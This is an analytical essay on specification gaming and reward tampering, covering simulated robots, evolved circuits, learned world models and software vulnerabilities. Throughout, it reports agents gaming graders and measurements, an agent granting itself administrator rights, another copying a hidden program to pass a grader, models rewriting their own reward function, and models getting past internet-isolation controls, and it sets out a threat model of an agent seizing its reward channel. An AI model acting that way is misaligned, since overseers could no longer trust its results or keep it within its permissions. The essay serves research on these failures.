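The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that exploit-prone agents will fail before they are trusted with important decisions, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so an agent that takes instructions too literally should fail early. They mention a boat-racing agent that circled the same targets for points and never finished the race, and expect that agents designed this way will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations.

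This explains crude exploits well. People would reject a walker that slides along the floor at its first demonstration. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) writes that the argument fails only if a misspecified goal looks close enough to the intended one that people deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, and then diverges from it severely. She found strong evidence that specification gaming occurs, mostly in toy environments, but no catastrophic example. She was unsure whether it would become serious enough to threaten humanity.

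Her review also includes a failure that early tests did not stop. A health-care screening system used predicted costs to estimate how sick patients were. Because unequal access to care reduced spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Checking how well the system predicted costs would not have exposed the problem. The cause was a poor choice of target, not an exploit found by an agent, but the same kind of check could also miss an exploit that leaves the measured result looking normal.

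Early tests have two further limits. The test environment may lack the flaw, so an agent's good behavior there doesn't show whether it would exploit the flaw elsewhere. The next version of the agent may also be better at finding flaws. Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable reinforcement-learning agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones when the reward was misspecified, sometimes very suddenly. A weaker agent's clean record is therefore limited evidence about its successor.

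Real systems also have defenders, which simulators almost never have. Narayanan and Kapoor point to financial controls, safety regulations, and layers of protection that do not depend on the agent's good behavior. They add that defenders can use AI to find flaws first. Google, for example, has used language models in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs.

The Michigan signals had a protective layer of this kind. Each intersection had a separate hardware unit with the permitted light combinations wired into a circuit board. If the controller signalled green in two conflicting directions, the unit overrode it and set the lights to a safe pattern, such as flashing red. The researchers controlled the software but could not bypass this unit over the network. The board blocked dangerous combinations whatever caused them, so its designers had not needed to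 foresee any particular software flaw.

But the unit protected only against the dangers its designers had listed. An attacker could still turn every light red or make the green phases very short. An attacker could also deliberately trigger the safe pattern. Ghena and colleagues note that this could be done remotely, while a technician had to visit the intersection to reset it, so an attacker could disable signals faster than the agency could restore them.

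Timing also mattered in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody caught them for almost a week, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Defenders did respond, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the credentials involved no longer worked by the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

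## Exploiting how the environment works and exploiting how success is measured

A simulated agent can get a score it does not deserve by exploiting environment dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state of the environment. It can also exploit outcome measurement, meaning the sensor, test, grader or person that turns what happened into a score. The objection that the real world has no physics bugs applies only to exploits of dynamics, because measurement can fail in the same way inside and outside a simulator.

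OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects, with people judging its behavior. The robot instead blocked the camera's view of the object with its gripper, which looked like a grasp from that angle. This fooled the judges without requiring any error in the simulated physics. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

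An observer who knew the complete state of the environment could tell the two kinds of exploit apart. The observer would confirm that the walker that hooked its legs together and slid had covered the distance in its score, but would report that the gripper had not grasped anything.

| | Exploits the dynamics | Exploits the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A walker hooks its legs together and slides | A gripper hovers between the camera and a ball, and a person takes this for a grasp |
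| Real | An agent obtains administrator rights to set the time on a post | An agent copies a hidden program, and the grader accepts the copy as a reconstruction |

Both real cases occurred while OpenAI was training its models, and OpenAI describes them in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The tasks were exercises, but the computers, permissions and grader were real.

In the timestamp case, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular date and hour. The interface had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with full privileges, used them to give itself administrator rights, and then changed the time. It received a positive reward.

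In the copying case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. A flaw in the setup let the agent write files to the place where the original was stored. The agent used this flaw to reach the original, copied it exactly into its submission and received a reward. The submission matched the original, but the match was no longer evidence that the agent could rebuild the library.

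The copying agent needed a software flaw to reach the answer, so its exploit combined both kinds. A capable agent could do something similar in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a specific sequence of moves. The agent could use the bug to set its own score.

A case's column also depends on what the agent was asked to do. A timestamp is normally a measurement because it records when something happened. If the task had been to publish before noon, changing the timestamp would have deceived whoever checked it. But the instruction was to make the timestamp show a certain time, and the agent did that.

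### Three routes from an action to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) gives a formal account of measurement exploits. It uses causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of its environment an agent could influence to gain reward. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

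Their main diagrams, combined and without the time steps, contain three routes from an action to a reward:

- action → state of the world → observation → reward
- action → observation channel → observation → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world. The observation channel carries data about that state to the reward function, through a camera or GPS receiver, for example. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They call this input tampering. The reward function is the program that converts the data into a number. An agent that inappropriately changes this program, or the feedback that trains it, commits reward function tampering. An example would be an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer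 and designs its own update that always gives it the maximum reward.

In this framework, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. Influencing a variable can be such a goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

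A small grid world shows how tampering can pay. The agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and its reward at each moment is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer intends a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with these values swapped. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects them. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which flips the sign of one value. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. The best possible reward per moment is 1 with the intended values, 2 with the swapped values, and 3 with both values set to 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward will therefore set both values to 1 and collect everything.

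In another version, the agent sees only four squares of the grid and can add fake diamonds to its view without changing the grid itself. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares in its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

The gripper case is less straightforward, because the camera correctly showed what was in front of it. Everitt and colleagues discuss the same difficulty using the example of an agent that holds a picture up to a camera. They define input tampering by whether the observations still track the features that matter for the task, within the range of variation the designer intended. Under this definition, turning a camera is normally acceptable, but blocking its view to fake a grasp is not.

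### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most defenses. They look instead for designs in which the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

In one design, the agent judges future states by its current reward function. It maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ is the reward function at time t, and k is the present. Changing the function later therefore earns no extra reward under the current one.

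This can still go wrong if the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behavior, because it then has a reason to protect the current one, including any mistakes in it. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will always guide it has no such reason, so it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles.

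That result depends on assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption would fail if, for example, other parties could inspect the reward function and the agent could win their cooperation by changing it.

Designers can counter input tampering by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its own lens can still know where the real ones are. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function interprets incorrectly.

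None of these designs would have stopped the timestamp agent. Its exploit earned reward by changing the actual state of the computer, which is how the designer wanted the agent to earn it. A designer who also cares how the agent changes that state has to include this in the reward or restrict what the agent can do.

### A boat race that fits neither column

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of specification gaming, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The example does not involve a flaw in either dynamics or measurement. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into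 other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

Every part of the game worked as its makers intended. The boat could turn, the targets came back, and the counter recorded each hit correctly. The mistake was using points as a stand-in for winning the race. Even with a perfect physics engine and scoreboard, the agent's best strategy would have been the same. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of case from tampering, because an agent can leave the reward function unaltered and still visit states that receive too much reward.

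Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat as a case of bad reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. They note that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position a value, and the reward for each move is the new position's value minus the old one's. These rewards cancel out around a closed loop, so driving in circles earns nothing, whereas rewards from targets that give points again on every lap do not cancel. According to OpenAI, however, the company used the game's existing score, which it assumed would reflect the goal of finishing, and did not design the points as an aid to learning.

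This matters for the argument that exploit-prone agents will fail early, because Narayanan and Kapoor use this boat as their example. Anyone watching the boat would see that it was not racing. A measurement exploit is harder to catch by watching, because it can work by misleading the people or programs meant to notice the failure.

### What each kind of exploit achieves outside a simulator

An exploit of a simulator's dynamics, such as the walker's slide, is useless outside the simulator, but an exploit of real-world dynamics can produce the result someone asked for. The post did show the requested time, and the agent that cancelled other people's gym bookings did get its user into the class. The harm comes from how the agent gets the result, such as by taking control of a computer without permission or taking another customer's place.

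Dynamics exploits therefore matter outside simulation, and anyone who holds the artifact view is wrong to infer otherwise from the walker. The exploits may be harder to notice in the real world, because a user who gets what they wanted has little reason to ask how. A training process that checks only the result will also reward them. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity. It also says that the vast majority of the cheating it observed was more ordinary, usually finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

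Designers can't always tell which unexpected methods they should discourage. OpenAI says that finding hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be exactly what people want from an intelligent agent. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped it win, and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. For software, permissions provide at least a partial test, because finding a faster way to use the access an agent was given is different from taking access nobody gave it.

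Measurement exploits bear on the real world directly, without an analogy from faulty physics. The gripper's trick relied on a line of sight, and a physical gripper could block a physical camera in the same way. Automatic graders are real programs even when the task is artificial, and OpenAI's models sometimes tried to mislead theirs during the July 2026 tests.

A defender of the artifact view could reply that the judges in the gripper experiment had unusually poor information. A person standing next to a physical robot could look from another side or try to pull the ball away, so such errors should be less common where people can inspect the result directly. This reply is weaker when people rely on a single camera, a set of tests or the agent's own report, and checking everything in person would remove much of the benefit of automation.

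### Whether advanced agents would take over their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would go beyond occasional exploits and seek control of the measurement itself. They reason that a reward signals that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. One possibility is that the satisfactory thing is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

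The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article about the paper by its authors, explains the idea with a magic box. The box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera reads.

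The agent can test this by putting a paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the box hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so controlling the camera would gain the agent 0.4 per step, and the agent would lose 1 unit of reward by running the test. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance of being true, the expected gain over 1,000 steps is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, which is more than the 1 unit lost. Over 10 steps the expected gain is only 0.04, so the test is not worth doing.

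The agent would then endanger people by using energy to protect the camera. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage it. The paper concludes that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and that people would not survive.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
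2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible and costs little.
5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do anything that theory does not rule out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

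The assumption about built-in preferences may well fail for an agent that has only seen chess positions. For such an agent, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer that stores the results of chess games. An agent that works in the wider world has more reason to consider how its reward reaches it, so good behavior in a closed simulator is weak evidence against the argument.

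The assumption that experimenting loses the agent little reward fails if the agent cares only about the near future, as in the 10-step example. Cohen and colleagues discuss this remedy, called myopia, along with others such as training agents to imitate people or to avoid risk. They have concerns about all of them. For example, myopia would rule out work that needs long-term planning.

The most influential objection is that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led the AI to put the trash away. If the AI later learns how the button works, it may see that if it pressed the button itself, it would be training itself to press buttons instead of clearing up trash. An AI that had come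 to care about clearing up trash would therefore have a reason not to press the button.

Turner compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but did not produce organisms that mainly pursue that goal. He accepts that an agent could come to value reward but rejects that it must. His essay leaves open how the argument applies to language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

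Defenders of Cohen and colleagues can reply that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar game after another must use the reward to find out what counts as success, and may then apply the same strategy elsewhere. Even if Turner is right, an agent can game a task without valuing reward for its own sake. The walker had no concept of reward, and the timestamp agent may only have been trying to follow its instructions.

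It is hard to test which side is right, because an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to help often behave identically. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of code, and the model adopts that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this by training a model on synthetic documents which teach it that the grader wants one thing and the user another. If the model then does what the grader wants, a wish to serve the user no longer explains its behavior. Such a test could reveal a model that seeks reward, though doing what a grader wants is still far from seizing control of the grader.

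Direct tampering has occurred in experiments, but rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but it was not eliminated by retraining the models to stop gaming or by training them to be harmless. The review describes the training sequence as artificial and leaves open whether models would do the same under more natural conditions.

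## What happens when exploits meet physical hardware and learned models

Researchers can test whether an exploit works outside its simulator by running the same controller somewhere else. Roboticists have done this since the 1990s, usually to build working robots rather than to study exploits. Others have run the search for a controller on physical hardware, or inside neural networks that imitate an environment.

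### Noise and the reality gap

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) described an early controlled test. The researchers simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across with eight infrared sensors, and set the simulation's constants from measurements of the real robot. They then used evolutionary search to produce small neural networks for two tasks: driving around an arena without hitting obstacles, and driving toward a desk lamp.

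For each task, the researchers ran the search five times with no random noise in the simulation, five with about as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with double that amount. Each of the 30 runs simulated about 11 hours of driving but took an hour or less on a computer. The researchers then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, with 10 as the best score.

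| Noise in the simulation | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each average covers only five networks, and the researchers judged the match by eye, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Two failures that they traced to a cause are more informative.

One network that evolved without noise drove around the arena in an endless loop by always turning exactly 90 degrees. It could not sense obstacles on one side, which did not matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice. If each turn is off by a random 2 degrees or so, the heading is typically off by 10 degrees after 25 turns. The robot left its loop and hit objects on its blind side.

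Another network, which evolved to seek light in a simulation with doubled noise, relied on the extra noise to move. When the robot faced the lamp, the light reaching its two main sensors was slightly too weak to drive the wheels. In the simulation, noise often pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall. The network's match score was 2.

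Both cases support the artifact view, because each controller relied on something that was true only in the simulator and failed without it. The second also shows that adding noise doesn't fully solve the problem, since the simulated noise can also be wrong. Most of the controllers transferred better than these two. Jakobi and colleagues never saw a network behave completely differently on the robot, but they note that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

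### Teaching the search where the simulator is wrong

Adding noise makes the whole simulation less precise, including the parts that are accurate. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, instead have the search account for the simulator's limits. Their method uses a transferability function to estimate, from a description of a candidate behavior, how well the simulator matches reality for that behavior. A regression algorithm uses data from a few trials on the real robot to make this estimate for untried behaviors. The search can then look for candidates that both score well and are likely to transfer.

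Suppose a bouncing gait covers 3 meters in simulation and a stepping gait covers 2. If the bouncing robot covers only half a meter in a real trial, the estimated match between simulation and reality falls for all similar gaits, and the search shifts toward stepping even though the faulty contact code is still in the simulator.

The estimate is a kind of score, so a search could in principle find behaviors that the regression wrongly predicts will transfer. Further trials on the robot would expose these behaviors but require more robot time.

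### Why domain randomization removes some exploits and leaves others

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training. One episode might have slippery ground and weak motors, and the next might have rough ground and a heavier body. The agent has to do well on average across these versions, so it gains little from a trick that needs one particular setting.

If an exploit gains G points in a fraction p of the versions and loses L points in the rest, its average value is

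pG − (1 − p)L.

An exploit that gains 10 points in one of 20 simulator versions and loses 1 point in each of the others averages 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 points, so training discourages it. If it works in every version, it averages the full 10 points and randomization does nothing to stop it. For example, Sims's swimmers would still gain false energy if their body mass varied randomly, because every version would still use Euler's method. Box surfing would still work if friction varied randomly, because every version would still let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

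Designers usually randomize the quantities they know they are unsure about. But many exploits come from assumptions the designers never thought to question, which stay fixed in every version of the simulator.

An agent with memory can also get around randomization by working out which version of the simulator it is in and using the exploit only where it works. In the example above, the exploit would then be worth +0.5 instead of −0.45. A good average score therefore does not prove that the exploit is gone, although it would do little harm on a real robot if the agent recognized that it did not apply there.

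### Search on a real chip

A search run on physical hardware has no simulation errors to exploit. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, ran an evolutionary search directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

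Telling the two signals apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. One signal repeats every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. He gave the search 100 logic cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds. The circuit had to measure times around a hundred thousand times longer than a single cell's delay, which many people thought was impossible.

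A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. A computer loaded each circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output. Each generation had 50 candidates, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells, including some with no chain of connections leading to the output. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

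Digital designers treat a logic gate as either on or off, and they follow rules, such as using a common clock, that keep this description accurate. But gates are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and the search was free to use any of the transistors' physical behavior. The result fits the failure of abstraction that Krakovna and colleagues describe, although it involved no simulator or software bug. It was not specification gaming, because the circuit did what Thompson wanted in a way he had deliberately allowed.

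The evolved circuit was fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson proposed a remedy that resembles domain randomization in hardware. Each candidate would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and would have to work on all of them.

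### The oscillator that became a radio

In a later experiment, the search did game its score. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors, with a target frequency of 25 kilohertz. Conventional oscillators use a capacitor for timing, but none was available to the search. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing frequencies within 1% of the target.

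Networks of transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Some circuits then scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified them. The signals fluctuated but apparently stayed steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

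The experiment already guarded against the 50 hertz hum from UK mains electricity by giving no credit for matching the target at 60 hertz or below, but that rule did not guard against the radio signals from the computers.

Even circuits that did oscillate could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as an electrical path to ground, and they failed without it. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with supposedly identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%.

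Bird and Layzell argue that this process is practically impossible to reproduce in simulation, because a simulation includes only the influences its author chose to model. Dharna and colleagues agree that the radio was possible only because the search ran in a physical medium. This weakens the assumption that an optimizer has less to exploit in the real world than in a simulator. Although reality lacks a simulator's errors, a laboratory contains stray signals, shared power lines and measuring instruments that most simulators leave out.

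A defender of the artifact view can reply that these conditions were unusually favorable for a search. Both experiments deliberately dropped the usual engineering constraints. Thompson's search could test a candidate in five seconds, and no configuration could damage the chip, whereas a robot that tried 250,000 random movements would probably wear out or break. The results also stopped working when small details changed, which would make them less useful to an agent that had to act in many places.

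A real exploit can still fail to transfer because the search fitted it closely to the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson's circuit, for example, lost some of its performance when he moved it from one corner of a physical chip to another.

### Simulators made of neural networks

Some agents now train inside learned simulators, also called world models. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the standard example of an agent exploiting one in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then trained entirely inside this learned simulator, scoring one point for every time step it survived, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute.

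In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. Nothing like this was possible in the actual game. The controller could also read the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that pushed the predictions in its favor.

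They made the learned game less predictable to prevent this. The network predicts a range of possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the actual game, averaging the results over 100 attempts.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the actual game |
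|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature was nearly perfect in the learned game, but in the actual game it lasted between five and six seconds, slightly worse than random play, which survived 210 steps. At that temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any behavior earned a near-perfect score and the controller had nothing to learn. Its high score was therefore not entirely the result of a clever exploit.

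At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the actual game than in training because the learned game was harder. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard, and the controller learned less. Scores in the learned game didn't show which temperature was best, and the two highest came from the settings that did worst in the actual game, so choosing a good temperature required tests in the actual game. Individual attempts also varied widely, with a spread of 556 steps around the best average.

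Random errors matter less than consistent ones. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that errors in a learned reward that average out to zero do not bias the updates made by a standard reinforcement-learning method. These errors only make the updates more variable, and this effect shrinks as the number of simulated attempts grows. An exploit needs an error that consistently favors the same behavior, such as fireballs that always vanish when the player moves in a certain way.

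Domain randomization can make errors in a learned game less consistent. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) does this by changing the parameters of the network that predicts the game, which produces new versions of it. An agent that trains in many versions cannot rely on a mistake found in only one. But all the versions come from the same recordings, so they may all lack whatever those recordings left out.

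### How accurate a learned model would have to be

A more accurate model should leave less to exploit, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy short of perfection can rarely rule exploitation out. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real environment, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected total reward in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

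J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The model then gives the higher rating to the policy that is worse in reality. The paper shows that when the range of possible policies is large enough, any model that rates some unequal policies as equal must also rank some worse policies above better ones, unless it rates every policy the same and is therefore useless. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety.

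Any reversal counts in this result, however small, even between two policies that nobody would use, so the result does not imply that training will find the reversal or that the consequences will be serious. The paper also considers a weaker definition that tolerates small reversals, and works out how far ahead an agent can plan before larger reversals become possible.

Planning distance matters because prediction errors accumulate. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, a 10-step prediction is entirely correct about 90% of the time. For 100 steps the figure is about 37%, and for the 2,100 steps of the Doom task it is practically zero.

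In *Dream-MPC* (2026), short predictions seem to have worked. The agent uses a learned model to plan a short way ahead, acts, and then replans from what actually happened. When the task was to swing a jointed pendulum upright, the predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly across 30 test episodes. The paper suggests that the short planning distance explains this and that replanning may also help, but the comparison covers only one task.

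Another approach is to keep correcting the model with real experience. *Physical AI* describes DayDreamer, a system that trains physical robots partly inside a learned model. The robot keeps collecting data with its latest policy while the system updates both the model and the policy. If the policy leads the robot into a situation that the model predicts wrongly, the robot's failure there becomes new training data. The legged robots whose recordings contained no falls had no such correction.

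These methods reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preference data to repair learned models, but still describes exploitation as the central vulnerability of this kind of training.

### Moving a policy and moving the search

Most transfer tests run a finished policy unchanged in a new environment. The results show fairly consistently that, as the artifact view holds, a policy that depends on an error in one simulator usually loses its advantage elsewhere. It may do worse than an ordinary policy, or even than random play.

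Testing an exploit in a new environment doesn't show what the search that found it would do there. To learn that, researchers have to let the search continue in the new environment, and the few results of this kind differ. After Thompson moved his population of circuits to another part of the chip, 100 more generations restored perfect performance, presumably because the circuits adapted to the physical details of the new cells. Jakobi and colleagues describe earlier work by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, whose controllers did badly when moved from a simulation to a real Khepera robot. A few more generations on the robot produced reliable controllers, so the search found the intended behavior instead of a new exploit.

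The results probably differed because each environment and scoring rule allowed different ways to succeed. A robot scored on driving fast and straight through a cluttered arena has few ways to do well without avoiding the obstacles. The circuits meant to oscillate could score well either by oscillating or by amplifying an outside signal, and the search found both solutions.

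## How many exploitable flaws real software and sensors contain

The exploits a search finds in a new environment depend on the flaws there. For an AI agent with access to real computers, those flaws include vulnerabilities in working software. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how common these vulnerabilities are, originally to decide whether finding and fixing them does any good.

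### Sparse or dense

In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) argued that the value of patching depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Suppose developers fix 100 vulnerabilities chosen at random. If the program had 120, there is an 83% chance that the fixes include the one an attacker would have used. If it had 10,000, the chance is 1%, and the patching has achieved almost nothing.

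The same reasoning applies to an agent that looks for shortcuts. Owners can repair their software much as Sims repaired his simulator if it has few flaws, but if it has many, each repair leaves the agent with nearly as many to exploit as before.

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* by Rescorla tested whether finding and patching flaws leaves fewer to find. If a release has N flaws and each has the same chance of being found in any month, the rate of discovery should fall as Nbe⁻ᵇᵗ, where b sets how fast it falls. Rescorla checked four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known vulnerabilities, and found no clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. His most generous estimate was that the number of remaining flaws halves every 2.5 years, but he could not rule out that it stays the same.

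This led him to doubt that researchers should disclose what they find. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it before everyone has installed the fix. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, C_pub the cost of attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra cost of secret attacks before it. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

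If the two costs are equal, p has to be above 50%. When there are very many flaws, an attacker's chance of finding any particular one is far below 50%.

By contrast, Ozment (2005) used more carefully collected data on a single system, OpenBSD 2.2, and the models that fitted the data indicated that its supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking.

Both findings could be right, because software varies. In *To Burn or Not to Burn*, Geer (2017) and the cryptographer Jon Callas wrote that stable code under stable management loses its vulnerabilities over time. They suggested that flaws may be sparse in any one program while the total amount of code grows too fast for researchers to keep up. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) had argued similarly, citing the widely used encryption library OpenSSL and the Chrome browser as programs that people can make secure by studying them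 intensively.

Other software gets much less attention. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites two security specialists who think vulnerabilities are dense in medical devices, and concludes that modern deployed software always has undiscovered vulnerabilities. An agent's chances of finding an exploitable flaw may therefore depend more on the worst-maintained system it can reach than on the average one.

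### How often two people find the same flaw

If vulnerabilities are sparse, people who search independently should often find the same ones. Two studies measured how often this happens. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used flaws reported to developers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, used a private collection of exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those responsible for fixing them.

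| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679, mostly serious, in four products | A second party reported the same flaw | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200, collected over 14 years | Someone else found the flaw and made it public | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% over the full period |

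Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries, because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Records can also be incomplete. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for at least two years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

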